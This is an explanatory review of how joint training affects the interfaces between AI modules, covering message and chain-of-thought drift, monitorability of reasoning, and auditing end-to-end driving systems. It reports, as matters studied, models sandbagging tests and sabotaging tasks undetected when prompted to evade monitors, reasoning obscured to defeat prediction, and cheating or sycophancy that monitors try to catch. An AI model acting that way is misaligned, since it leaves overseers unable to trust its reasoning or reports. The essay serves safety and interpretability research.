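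Success rates also suggest that the plans had little influence. With DeepSeek-V4, success on the household tasks was 44% without a plan and 48% with one. On the software tasks, it was 38.4% without a plan and 36.0% with one. These small differences could mean that the agent mostly ignored its plans, or that it followed them but they didn't help.

Suppose a jointly trained version of such a system preserved 30% of its plans. Joint training would be a likely cause of the loss if the system had preserved 60% before, but if it had preserved only 27%, as DeepSeek-V4 did on the household tasks, most of the plans were already being lost. Lee and colleagues could attribute their translators' drift to joint training because they knew the English had scored 27.18 beforehand.

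Developers can also enforce a plan through the program that runs the agents, and the study tested programs that give agents the steps in the plan's declared order. With a program that split each task into subgoals, DeepSeek-V4's success rose from 48% to 84% on the household tasks and from 36% to 44% on the software tasks. A program that tried several plans and kept the best result reached 92% on the household tasks, though it also had more attempts. These programs guarantee the order of the steps, but not that an agent interprets a step such as "check the drawer" as intended, so joint training could still change what the words mean.

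### Passing vectors instead of words

Agents can also exchange latent features instead of text, which lets developers train the agents jointly with gradients and lets each message hold much more information. A vector of 256 numbers, stored at 16 bits each, can hold 4,096 bits, whereas choosing one of the 500 orders in MiniRTS conveys at most about 9 bits.

In the translation experiment, Lee and colleagues also trained a network to translate French captions directly into German, with vectors as its only intermediate result. It scored 30.73, compared with 28.08 for the best pair that communicated in English. But without the English sentence, a person could no longer see whether an error came from misunderstanding the French or from writing the German.

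One of the speakers that Lazaridou and colleagues tested had never learned English and communicated in sequences of arbitrary symbols. The listener trained with it picked the right scene 98% of the time, compared with 94% for the listener paired with the best speaker that had learned from human captions. People who tried to pick the scene from the arbitrary symbols did no better than guessing.

Latent messages also make the usual tests harder to carry out or interpret. When a swap fails, it may be unclear whether the agents encode different information or the same information in different coordinates, as the networks for human movement did. To intervene on a latent message, a tester must find which change to the vector corresponds to, say, a different order, whereas with text the tester can just rewrite the sentence.

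Still, vectors are less misleading than text that has drifted, because nobody would read a list of 256 numbers as ordinary language. Someone who reads "punk" in a message about a child will form a false belief about the picture, and can't tell from the word that its meaning has changed.

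## Does reasoning text drift when only the answer is rewarded?

A language model that uses a chain of thought works in two stages. It writes reasoning text z for a question x, then produces an answer y from the question and the text together:

π(z, y | x) = π(z | x) · π(y | x, z)

The reasoning text is the interface between the stage that writes it and the stage that produces the answer. The second stage also sees the question, so it can bypass the text, as with driving rationales. A single network both writes and reads the text, unlike in a pair of language agents, so a training step that changes how the network writes a word can also change how it reads that word.

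Reasoning models learn to write these texts largely through reinforcement learning on outcomes. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) defines this as training in which only the final token of the model's output affects the reward. In the common version, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program compares the final answer with the known one and gives a reward of 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. A sentence in a successful attempt becomes more likely whether it was clear, muddled or unnecessary.

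### Three theorems about drift

Sullivan and Koller measure drift with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two probability distributions. Let P be the distribution of reasoning and answers that people would write. The drift of a model π is

LD(π) = E_x [ Σ P(z, y | x) · ln( P(z, y | x) / π(z, y | x) ) ]

where the sum runs over every possible pair of text and answer, and E_x averages over questions. Drift is zero if the model writes exactly as people do, and large if it gives very low probability to things that people would write. Nobody can compute P, but the proofs only require that it exists and gives every text some probability, however small.

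Sullivan and Koller's first theorem is that a reward for correct answers puts no upper limit on drift. They treat a training run as any sequence of models whose expected reward never falls. For each question, they pair the best answer with the text that people would be least likely to write. A model can move its probability towards this pair step by step without its expected reward ever falling. As it does, the probability of every other text approaches zero, so the drift grows without limit.

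According to the second theorem, drift does have a finite limit under supervised training on fixed examples. Here, a run means any sequence of models that never gets worse at predicting the examples. Drift is limited because a model that gave almost no probability to human-like text would predict the examples badly. The limit depends on the starting model and on how far the examples are from human language.

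The third theorem is that any cap on drift also caps the reward. The best possible model gives all its probability to the most likely answer and none to the others, which makes its drift infinite. Mixing a little of it into the best model under the cap always raises the reward, so the mixture must exceed the cap. Sullivan and Koller take this as a sign that developers may be unable to keep reasoning monitorable at the frontier without losing performance.

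### What the theorems leave open

The first theorem describes what the reward permits. Sullivan and Koller construct the sequence of models by hand, and their proof uses no learning algorithm, so it doesn't show what training would do. They acknowledge this and cite work suggesting that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the starting model.

Text can also look ordinary when drift is infinite. Suppose people solve a problem in two equally common ways, and a model learns to use the first way 99% of the time. Its drift is 1.6. If it uses the first way 99.9999% of the time, its drift is 6.2, and the drift keeps rising as the second way disappears. Yet everything the model writes is an ordinary human solution. The proof of the first theorem would also work if the model settled on the most natural text instead of the least natural. So although the theorem shows that the reward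 doesn't rule out gibberish, a high KL divergence isn't evidence that a model is writing it.

The limit in the second theorem is finite but could be enormous. Sullivan and Koller accept that a particular supervised run may drift further than a reinforcement learning run on the same task.

The third theorem has the most worrying conclusion, and it can hold even if the reasoning text doesn't change. Suppose people answer a question correctly 90% of the time, and a model writes exactly the same reasoning but answers correctly more often.

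| Correct answers | Drift |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0 |
| 99% | 0.14 |
| 99.9% | 0.37 |
| 99.99% | 0.60 |

A cap of 0.37 would limit this model to 99.9% accuracy. As the theorem implies, the cap would lower the maximum accuracy, but only slightly. The drift comes entirely from the answers.

Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the answers alone can account for the drift, but argue that this still counts as a change in language. If a model wrote human-like reasoning on a problem that people usually get wrong, and then gave the right answer, its correct conclusion would come after incorrect reasoning. They infer that the reasoning must have acquired a new meaning. But the model might instead be ignoring the reasoning, which would be bypass. The model could also earn the reward by writing a clear and correct solution that people rarely find. This too would count as drift under the definition, though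 a person could read and check every line.

### Thirty small training runs

Sullivan and Koller also trained three small models, Llama-3.2-1B, Gemma-3-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. They trained each model five times with reinforcement learning and five times on written solutions.

To measure legibility, they cut off each reasoning text at ten points, from 0% to 90% of its length. Three other small models read each fragment without seeing the question and guessed which answer the writer would give. A guess counted as correct if it matched the writer's answer, even when that answer was wrong. In a second test, the readers were the other four models given the same kind of training.

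The researchers expected more drift on tasks that were new to a model. Before training, the models kept inventing and answering more questions after they had answered the one they were given, and the reward counted only the last answer. Qwen's first answer was often right, so about two thirds of its improvement came from learning to stop, while Llama and Gemma had to learn to solve the problems.

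| Result | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct before training, first or last answer | 8% | 3% | 61% |
| Correct after reinforcement learning | 23% | 12% | 79% |
| Correct after supervised training | 32% | 24% | 63% |
| Difference in legibility | −0.24 | −0.17 | 0.02 |
| The same, at similar accuracy | −0.28 | −0.18 | 0.01 |
| Difference in legibility to sister models | −0.17 | −0.09 | 0.56 |
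| The same, at similar accuracy | −0.15 | −0.14 | 0.39 |

The differences summarise all ten cut-off points, and a negative number means the text was harder to follow after reinforcement learning than after supervised training. Llama and Gemma became less legible by this measure and Qwen did not, as the researchers had predicted.

This is reasonable evidence that reinforcement learning can lead to less legible text than supervised training. It is weaker evidence that novelty is the reason, because it compares different models rather than different tasks. Qwen is the only model in the "familiar" group, and it is also the largest and most accurate. Training one model on both familiar and unfamiliar tasks would be a better test.

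The result for sister models resembles a failed swap test. Sullivan and Koller conclude that each run drifts in its own direction, so even a copy trained on the same data may be a poor monitor. But the supervised models shared a style because they all imitated the same written solutions. Reinforcement learning provided no solutions to imitate, so the models it trained could be less legible to one another even if no run developed its own language.

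The examples are more like ordinary carelessness than a private code. In one problem, a dog's grooming costs $100 and the owner gets a 30% discount. Llama wrote "The total cost of the dog is $100", took off the discount and correctly answered $70. In another, Lily has 50 friends and Amy has 20 more than Lily. Gemma wrote that Lily had 100 friends in total, added 20 and reached the correct combined total of 120. Someone checking this reasoning could read it easily but would be misled about what cost $100 and how many friends Lily has.

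After reinforcement learning, the models still depended on the reasoning they wrote. When the researchers replaced it with a text of similar length about another question, the probability of the original answer typically fell by about 0.6 for Llama, 0.4 for Gemma and 0.9 for Qwen. The models therefore didn't ignore the reasoning completely, but the test doesn't show that they used its words in their ordinary sense, because the replacement changed every number and name at once.

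*Aligning Thoughts with Answers* (2026) measures mismatch more directly. Given an image, its model reasons about which object a person needs, names the object and draws a box around it. Reinforcement learning rewarded only the overlap between the predicted box and the true one. The share of test samples with a correct box but the wrong object name rose from 4.01% to 4.98%. Across 10,000 samples, 229 had this mismatch only after training and 132 only before, a difference too large to be chance.

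The model had learned from supervised examples of written reasoning before reinforcement learning, but this didn't prevent the mismatch from increasing. However, about four fifths of the final mismatch was already there when reinforcement learning began.

### Illegible reasoning, or a badly configured server?

Larger models have produced much stranger text. Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, tested 14 models and found that three of them, R1, R1-Zero and QwQ, often mixed nonsensical phrases, random words and non-English characters into their reasoning, then returned to coherent text in their final responses. Claude models' reasoning was more legible. Within a family of similarly trained models, larger ones tended to write less legible reasoning, and legibility fell on harder questions.

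When Jose cut the reasoning off where it fell below a threshold of legibility and made the models answer from what came before, accuracy fell by 53%. The models apparently benefited from text that people couldn't read. But cutting clear reasoning short would probably lower accuracy too, so the drop doesn't show that the illegibility itself was useful.

A more basic problem with the R1 results concerned where the model was hosted. R1 is an open model that many companies host, and Jose had used one of them. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, the blogger nostalgebraist ran the same code with another host. Both runs asked 100 difficult science questions three times each, and GPT-4o graded how illegible the reasoning was.

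| Result for R1 | Original host | New host |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

The remaining answers were partly correct. No response from the new host scored above 5 for illegibility. In the original run, 60 responses scored at least 7, and 42 of those gave wrong answers. With the new host, the share of wrong answers fell from 78% to 48% on the questions that had produced the least legible reasoning.

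A faulty setup at the original host explains the results better than the idea that R1 learned an efficient private language in training. If the strange text had been such a language, the host that produced more of it should have done at least as well. Jose found the rerun convincing and agreed that the paper had not properly supported some of its claims.

Jose still defends the finding that models make some use of illegible reasoning, and points out that such text could help a model even if clear reasoning would have helped more. The results for Qwen models such as QwQ may depend less on the host, though Jose isn't confident of that. Before attributing strange text to training, researchers need to check that the model is running properly, for example by comparing its accuracy across hosts.

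R1's developers reported a related problem. According to Sullivan and Koller, R1-Zero, which learned to reason without supervised examples, switched between English and Chinese, and penalizing the switching made its text more readable but the model less accurate. This is some practical evidence of a trade-off between readability and performance. However, bilingual people also switch languages, and Sullivan and Koller are unsure whether R1-Zero's switching counts as drift.

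### Readable, faithful or useful to a monitor

Studies of whether training damages reasoning text often measure different properties.

| Property | What it requires | Example of a test |
|---|---|---|
| Legibility | a reader can follow the text | another model guesses the answer from part of the reasoning |
| Faithfulness | the text reflects how the model reached its answer | an intervention test on the reasoning |
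| Monitorability | a monitor can predict a particular property of the model's behaviour | a monitor reads the reasoning and judges whether the model cheated |

A text can have one of these properties without the others. A fluent justification that the model invented after settling on an answer is legible but not faithful. Garbled text that contains the words "trick the tests" may be enough for a monitor to detect cheating, even if nobody can follow the rest. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues give the example of faithful reasoning in French, which is useless to a monitor that doesn't know French.

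Researchers define legibility in several ways. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) notes that some ask people whether they can follow a text, while others ask a strong AI model. A strong reader can fill in missing steps that a weaker one can't, so whether a text counts as legible may depend on the judge.

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, tested whether readers can tell which steps of a legible text matter. They took mathematical reasoning by Qwen3 models and, after every step, had the model continue 50 times from that point. The importance of a step a, written after the text s, is its advantage

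A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

where V is the probability of reaching the original final answer before the step and Q the probability after it. In one geometry solution, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup, and the probability didn't change. Later it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A, and the probability rose from about 52% to 94%. The two sentences look equally important on the page.

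Capable language models trying to identify the important steps scored above a simple baseline but well below the best achievable score. A model trained to do this did reasonably well on solutions with wrong answers and poorly on those with right answers. So even a reader who understands every sentence may not know which ones affected the answer.

Du and colleagues also found that a correct answer is often likely before the reasoning begins. With its longer "thinking" mode on, the smallest model was more likely than not to reach the correct answer from every point in the text, including the start, in 61% of responses, compared with 24% with the mode off. They describe these problems as effectively solved before the response begins. A more cautious reading is that the exact wording of the reasoning doesn't matter much, since each of the 50 continuations contained fresh reasoning that the model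 may well have needed.

### Does reinforcement learning make models harder to monitor?

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues warned that the ability to monitor reasoning may be fragile and asked developers to consider how their decisions affect it. Guan and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, then measured it during training. Their score is

g-mean² = TPR × TNR

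TPR is how often the monitor detects the property when it is present, and TNR is how often the monitor clears a case when the property is absent. A monitor that guesses at random scores 0.25. The tests cover behaviour such as cheating on impossible coding tasks, flattering the user and following a hint.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) tracked two large training runs, for OpenAI o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max. Average monitorability rose at the start of both and then stayed mostly steady, apart from a noticeable dip in the middle of the Codex Max run. Monitorability largely followed the length of the reasoning. The paper concludes that reinforcement learning at that scale doesn't materially degrade monitorability, but warns that these are only two runs and that much larger ones could have a different effect.

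The tests can detect a severe loss. When Guan and colleagues rewarded a smaller model for reasoning that made its later actions hard to predict, its score on them fell sharply. The model mostly wrote much less reasoning, and later filled it with single words such as "Weasel".

Smaller losses are easier to miss, partly because of how the hint tests work. In an example from Guan and colleagues, a model picks a certain option 25% of the time without a hint and 85% of the time with one. When the model picks that option after seeing the hint, the researchers can't tell whether the hint caused the choice. They know only that the hint caused at least (0.85 − 0.25)/0.85, or 71%, of these answers, so a monitor that flags 71% of them gets a perfect true positive rate. But in this example the model follows the hint 80% of the time and guesses otherwise, which means the hint caused 94% of these answers,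 and the monitor could miss a quarter of those and still get a perfect score.

The choice of monitor also matters. Guan and colleagues used only OpenAI models as monitors, and they acknowledge that OpenAI's own models may have scored higher because the monitors use language in similar ways. If a company's models all drift in a similar way, such a monitor could follow reasoning that would baffle a person. The scores could therefore have stayed stable even if the reasoning became harder for people to read.

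The effect also depends on the training tasks. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, trained two small reasoning models on different kinds of tasks, rewarding only accuracy and format. The table shows the average change in g-mean² on science, coding and general questions.

| Training tasks | Best gain in steps 0–300 | Further change in steps 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
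| Following instructions | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All kinds | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| All except following instructions | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

Mixed tasks and instructions helped most. Training one of the models only on science made it harder to monitor on coding questions. The early gains are somewhat overstated because each is measured at the highest point in the first 300 steps, and a score that only fluctuated would also peak above its start. The differences between kinds of task are more informative.

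Models that got better at the tasks didn't reliably become easier to monitor. When monitorability did improve, Xiong and colleagues found no sign that the gains came from answers depending more strongly on the reasoning. The gains went along with less varied responses and more attention to the prompt. This makes sense for tests that plant a hint in the prompt, since a model that attends to the hint is more likely to mention it. Monitorability can therefore improve without any improvement in faithfulness.

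Sullivan and Koller's KL divergence can rise when a model's responses become less varied, but in these experiments less varied responses tended to be easier to monitor. One group can therefore report more drift and the other better monitoring without contradicting each other.

### A fall in monitorability in GPT-6 Astra

Newer results are less reassuring. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports a "substantial" fall in monitorability from Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's earlier runs, monitorability had tracked the length of the reasoning. Shorter reasoning can't be the whole explanation here, because Astra scores significantly lower at most output lengths, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

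The main problem OpenAI describes is that Astra is less likely to write down incriminating information and better at controlling what its reasoning contains. When OpenAI pushed it to evade monitors, it could deliberately underperform in tests, and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks, without being detected. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hid reasoning inside innocent-looking text, and therefore thinks the risk may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. A legibility test could miss these omissions completely, because leaving out a sentence doesn't make the others harder to read.

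OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. But OpenAI also reports lower scores on its standard evaluations in the passages of the card quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*.

This evidence doesn't establish that rewarding answers caused the fall, because the two finished models differ in more than the amount of reinforcement learning. Forkast, a news site, reports that Astra uses recurrent depth, a design in which the network runs some of its layers repeatedly before producing each word. Such a network can do more of its computation in latent features, which would make the written reasoning less necessary even if the training hadn't changed. Scores from successive stages of Astra's training, like those for o3, would help separate the two explanations.

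## What can an auditor still check in a jointly trained system?

Which checks still work after joint training depends on what the auditor wants to know. An investigator looking into a crash needs to know why the car chose its path, while a monitor running in the car only has to check whether the path is safe.

The table shows which properties of the interface matter for four audit tasks. A "stable reading" means that there is no semantic drift.

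| Audit task | Accuracy | Stable reading | No leakage | No bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the faulty module after an accident | not needed | needed | needed | needed |
| Checking a proposed path during operation | needed | needed in the sender | not needed | not needed |
| Replacing one module | needed, but not sufficient | needed | needed | needed |
| Certifying modules separately | needed | needed | needed | needed |

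### Finding the faulty module after an accident

An investigator who looks for the earliest error doesn't need the intermediate outputs to be accurate, but does need an independent record, such as camera images, to compare them with. If one of the other properties is missing, the investigator can reach a wrong conclusion:

- **Drift.** If joint training has made the detector and the planner swap "cyclist" and "pedestrian", the log shows a wrong label before the crash. The investigator blames the detector, although the planner interpreted the label as intended.
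- **Leakage.** The investigator clears a detector whose label was right, although something else in its output misled the planner.
- **Bypass.** The investigator blames or clears a module because of an output that had no influence on the path.

In an invented accident, a car is driving at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) when a pedestrian steps off the kerb 35 m ahead. From then on, the display shows a correct box around the pedestrian, with a confidence of 0.62. The car doesn't brake and hits the pedestrian.

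The investigator first checks whether the box appeared in time. With a delay of half a second and braking at 6 m/s², the car needs

13.9 · 0.5 + 13.9² / (2 · 6) ≈ 23 m

to stop, so there was enough room. In a conventional stack, where later modules receive only the box, the investigator could now rule out the detector. In a jointly trained system, the same log fits several explanations. The planner may have failed to respond to a clear signal. The pedestrian's vector may have held the right position but a wrong prediction that the pedestrian would stay on the kerb. Or joint training may have made the confidence score carry information about who will enter the road, so that the planner doesn't brake for scores below 0.7.

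Engineers can narrow this down by replaying the recorded sensor data, if they still have the exact version of the software that was driving. The results below are also invented.

| Change in the replay | Result | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the box | same path | the box alone did not determine the path |
| Raise the score to 0.95 | same path | a low score alone did not prevent braking |
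| Insert the vector of a pedestrian who is already crossing | the car brakes | the planner can respond to a pedestrian in that place |

The box was correct and the planner could respond, so the original vector probably lacked something the planner needed. An investigator who looked only at the display would have blamed the planner.

Engineers can use the replay to find a change that would have prevented the crash, but not to determine which module was at fault. They could have made the encoder represent the pedestrian's motion more strongly, or made the planner respond to a weaker signal. They can attribute a misplaced box to the detector because there is a specification for boxes, but nobody has specified what the vector should contain.

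### Checking a proposed path during operation

A monitor that rejects any path through a detected object works no matter how the planner arrived at the path, so leakage and bypass don't affect it. This monitor could have stopped the car in the invented accident, because the box was correct.

For the monitor to work, the detector's outputs have to be accurate and keep their ordinary meaning. If a pedestrian is missing from the list, the monitor wrongly treats the road as clear. If joint training has swapped the labels "cyclist" and "pedestrian", the monitor may use the wrong speed for a cyclist and approve a path that the cyclist is about to cross.

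Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, described a design of this kind in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* in December 2025. Waymo says the parts of its driving model pass learned embeddings to each other, and gradients flow through the whole model during training. One encoder combines camera, lidar and radar data. A vision-language model helps with unusual scenes, for example by prompting the car to turn around when a vehicle ahead is on fire. A decoder uses the output of both to predict other road users' behaviour and generate paths.

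Waymo's model also outputs structured representations of objects, semantic attributes and road elements. Waymo uses these for safety validation while driving, for simulation and for feedback in training. A separate validation layer in the car then verifies the proposed paths.

This design can help engineers check paths without explaining them. If the layer rejects a path for running through a pedestrian, an engineer learns what was wrong with the path but not why the model proposed it. The layer may also approve a path that the model chose for a bad reason, such as following the car ahead regardless of the traffic light. Waymo doesn't report how much its paths depend on the structured objects and how much on the embeddings, so it is unclear whether the objects explain the paths.

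The check may also miss what the planner misses, as with PARA-Drive. Suppose in 10,000 encounters with pedestrians, the encoder misses the pedestrian once, and the planner chooses a dangerous path ten times although the pedestrian is on the list. A perfect check against that list prevents ten of the eleven failures. Only a check with a separate source of information could prevent the other one. Waymo calls its layer independent, but its posts don't describe what perception the layer uses, and the decoder that generates the paths also produces signals for validating them.

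### What the companies disagree about

In August 2026, Waymo criticised "pure" end-to-end driving, meaning a model that turns raw pixels directly into steering commands. Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) warns that it is hard to understand how such systems make decisions. It calls the validation layer, which checks each path against physical limits and traffic laws, "non-negotiable" for driving safely at scale without a human. The layer only partly addresses Waymo's criticism, because catching a bad decision doesn't make it easier to understand.

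Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* that pure end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety bar at its scale. Axios notes that the standards Waymo recommends also favour Waymo, which has a long head start in testing. Waymo's 200 million miles are evidence about the whole system, including its lidar, radar and detailed maps, so we can't tell from them how much the validation layer contributes.

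The companies on the other side give different reasons for their approach.

Tesla's vice president of AI software, Ashok Elluswamy, explained the company's choice in a post on X. In *Introduction*, the blogger qwagrox quotes his arguments that human values are easier to learn from data than to write down, and that the interface between perception, prediction and planning is ill-defined. Teslarati also quotes him as saying that gradients flowing from the controls back to the sensors optimise the whole network. Elluswamy concedes that modular systems may be easier to develop and debug at first.

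The main reason Wayve, a British company, gives for training end to end is generalisation. Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, an investor's summary of an interview with Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, says the company's approach can adapt to new vehicles and cities in weeks. Kendall expected one large network to outperform hand-coded modules.

*Redefining safety*, from the driverless-truck developer Waabi, calls the company's jointly trained system "fully interpretable" and says that Waabi can see exactly why a decision was made. Self Drive News' *Waabi Driver Unveiled* describes the system as modular, with interpretable intermediate representations. Such representations would make checking possible, but to show that they explain a decision, Waabi would have to show that editing them changes the truck's path as their meaning implies. Its safety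 page reports no such test.

The disagreement is therefore narrower than it sounds from the slogans. Waymo also trains its model end to end, and it abandoned the many small modules of its early system because they were unmaintainable. Elluswamy's point about ill-defined interfaces is a good reason to let a planner use vectors. It is a weaker argument against also producing a list of objects and checking the path against it, because the planner still uses the vectors and loses no information.

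### A check that names the fact behind each change

Jain, Mahindrakar and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Steering*, measured whether this kind of check improves driving. They froze an end-to-end planner, Drive-JEPA, which proposes 32 paths and chooses the one it scores highest. A separate vision-language model, the reasoner, looked at the camera images and wrote a sheet of facts about the scene. A fixed program then removed any path that would

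- leave the stated free width by more than 0.5 m,
- pass within 0.5 m of a stated road user,
- enter an oncoming lane,
- cross the stop line at a red light, or
- continue more than 3 m past the first point where the car had to stop.

The car took the highest-ranked of the remaining paths, or the planner's original choice if none remained. The reasoner was outside the planner, which stayed frozen, so training could not create a private code between them.

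The main test, navhard, has 225 groups of difficult scenes, partly simulated. Its score, out of 100, depends on avoiding collisions and traffic violations, and on factors such as progress and comfort. Without the check, the planner scored 41.2. The table gives the score with the check and its gains over three alternatives, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Result | Reasoner's facts | Exact facts |
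|---|---|---|
| Score with the check | 43.6 | 45.6 |
| Gain over no check | 2.4 (0.1 to 4.7) | 4.4 (2.4 to 6.4) |
| Gain over facts from another scene | 3.5 (1.0 to 5.9) | 4.4 (2.4 to 6.5) |
| Gain over the matched control | 2.0 (−0.1 to 4.2) | 3.6 (1.7 to 5.6) |

The matched control switches to the planner's next-best path on the same frames, without using any facts. It is needed because the planner's first choice may be so poor on those frames that almost any other path would be better. The control accounts for only about 0.4 of the 2.4 points, but the remaining 2.0 is uncertain because its interval includes zero.

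Exact facts, which the researchers computed from maps and annotations, gave a clear margin of 3.6 points. Correct facts can therefore improve this planner's driving, but it is still unclear whether the reasoner's facts were good enough to do so.

On real camera images, the reasoner missed 35% of red lights, and 23% of the lights it called red were not red. It also described the road as clear in a fifth of the real scenes where the car had to stop. A missed red light causes no intervention, so an auditor who reviews only the interventions will never find it.

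The reasons the auditor does find may also be wrong. The check changed the path in 1,221 frames, and the simulator confirmed the stated fact in 40% of them. This figure only approximates the share of true facts, because a path that passes 0.3 m from a real pedestrian breaks the program's rule without causing a collision in the simulator. But 40% is far too low for an auditor to accept the stated reasons without checking them.

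Further training on the most common errors, including red lights near a stop line, made the facts more accurate, but the gain from using the check rather than no check fell from 2.4 to 1.2 points. The intervals are wide enough that this drop may be due to chance, but the result is no evidence that better average accuracy will improve driving.

Jain and colleagues also gave the same facts to two learned components, and neither improved detectably. A component that re-ranked the planner's paths scored 35.5 with the facts and 36.7 without them. A retrained version of the planner's scoring module scored 39.4 with the facts and 40.8 without them. Both differences are within the margin of error.

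Removing the facts changed the re-ranker's choice in more than a third of frames, so it did use them. But its chosen path agreed with the fact sheet only about half the time, and nobody could tell which fact had led to which choice. These results don't rule out that learned components can use such facts well, because both components scored below the original planner even without the facts, and the retrained module was trained on exact facts but tested on the reasoner's error-prone ones.

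Most of the best system's improvement came from parts that don't use the reasoner's facts. A learned path scorer and a component that keeps consecutive plans consistent raised the score from 41.2 to 51.8. Using the facts to limit how far the car could travel added only 0.3 points. On navtest, a larger set of mostly ordinary scenes, the limit lowered the score from 90.2 to 88.2.

On navtest, the limit raised the score by 3.7 points in the 344 scenes where the original planner failed a basic safety check and lowered it by 2.1 points elsewhere. In the difficult scenes, facts from another scene worked about as well as the correct ones. Stopping earlier may therefore have helped there whether or not the stated reason was correct.

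The rule-based check clearly helps in a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use) because a reviewer can see which fact removed a path and compare that fact with the map. In this respect it passes an intervention test by design, unlike most planners that researchers have tested. But it explains only why the car did not take the original path. The planner's own scores still determine which of the remaining paths the car takes.

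### Replacing one module

A team that wants to install a new detector and keep the old planner can test the two together. This is a swap test, like those in MiniRTS, and it can reveal that the planner misreads the new detector's output.

A more accurate detector isn't always a safer replacement. Suppose the old detector placed boxes half a metre too close to the car, and during joint training the planner learned to compensate by leaving a smaller margin around them. If a new detector placed the boxes perfectly, the car would pass half a metre closer to cyclists. An auditor who compared only detection scores would wrongly conclude that the car had become safer.

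Leakage causes a similar mistake. If the old detector's confidence scores also encoded whether the road was wet, and the planner relied on this, the car may brake too late in the rain with a new detector whose scores don't encode it. Testing the new detector and planner together only on dry roads wouldn't reveal the problem.

The effect of a bypass on a swap test depends on where the planner gets its information. A planner that works directly from the camera image passes any swap test, so the auditor may wrongly conclude that it works with the new detector's boxes. A planner that uses the old detector's internal vectors may fail when the detector is replaced, even though the boxes look the same, because those vectors change.

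Schuler, Scotti and Mirandola (2026) argue in *Beyond Monolithic Models* that when developers train all parts of a system together end to end, changing one part changes the inputs of the others, so a small update may require testing the whole system again. They propose "symbolic seams", checkpoints between modules where a program validates each output and records which version of the rules it applied. For a learned module, the rules can cover formats, ranges and statistical properties, such as whether predictions made with 0.9 confidence are right 90% of the time.

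Checks at a seam could reveal that a new detector's confidence scores are badly calibrated. They might miss the code for wet roads, because all the scores could stay within the permitted range and be well calibrated on average. Schuler and colleagues limit the guarantee to the declared interface, so it doesn't cover whether later reasoning is complete. Their paper is an architectural proposal and doesn't show how much less testing a real car would need if it had seams.

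### Certifying modules separately

Separate certification relies on combining two guarantees. Let A(x) be all the object lists that the specification permits in situation x. The detector's certificate says that its output f(x) belongs to A(x). The planner's certificate says that the path g(b) is safe in situation x for every list b in A(x). It follows that

g(f(x)) is safe in situation x

without anyone having tested the two together. If the detector's guarantee fails in a share p of situations and the planner's in a share q, the whole system's guarantee fails in at most p + q of them.

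Inaccuracy or a change in the detector's labels should show up when testers compare its output with the specification. Leakage and bypass are harder to notice. With bypass, the planner's path in the car depends on vectors that its certificate doesn't cover, so the auditor wrongly concludes that two certified modules make a safe car. With leakage, the planner would have to be safe for every permitted confidence score, to every decimal place. Testers who always enter 1.0 may certify a planner that behaves differently at 0.91.

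The specification can also omit something important even if every permitted value is correct. Ullrich and colleagues compare two roads with similar free space ahead. One is a highway with a queue in the next lane, and the other passes a school that has just let out, where children may step out from between parked vehicles. A planner that received only the free space would have no reason to drive more slowly past the school, and an auditor who certified both modules against that interface would miss the danger.

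The alternative is to test the whole car, but evidence about rare crashes takes a long time to collect. If human drivers had one fatal crash per 100 million miles, a fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher (at the human rate, the chance of no fatal crash over that distance is e⁻³ ≈ 0.05). After retraining, it is unclear how many of those miles still count as evidence about the new version. Certified modules with fixed interfaces could reduce this problem, because updating one would leave the others' certificates valid.

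### Should developers supervise the process or the outcome?

In *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of the research organisation Ought argue that developers should build systems from steps that people understand, and should supervise those steps directly instead of optimising the whole system for its final results.

One of their reasons is that the results of many tasks, such as long-range forecasts or policy decisions, arrive too late to learn from, while people can judge the reasoning straight away. Another is that a system optimised for a measured result may score well in ways its developers did not intend, which becomes more dangerous as systems grow more capable. They also worry that developers who come to depend on outcome-based systems would find it hard to move away from them.

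The outcome of a driving decision is usually known quickly, but serious crashes are too rare to provide much of the training signal. Developers therefore use substitutes such as the distance from a human driver's path. A planner without camera input can score well on these measures, which supports the concern about unintended solutions.

Forcing a system to use readable steps sometimes makes it perform worse, as it did for the bird models and the planners that received boxes. The usual explanation is that people can't list everything that matters in advance. But labelling the modules of a text network slightly improved its answers, and restricting translation agents to ordinary English improved their translations into German. The effect on performance seems to depend on how much the readable steps leave out and on whether joint training would otherwise have found a good solution.

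Supervising the steps also achieves little if the decision bypasses them, as in UniAD, or if they carry information beyond their intended meaning, as sequentially trained concepts did. To get the benefits that Stuhlmüller and Byun describe, developers would have to restrict what passes between the steps as well as reward good steps, and most of the loss in performance comes from that restriction.

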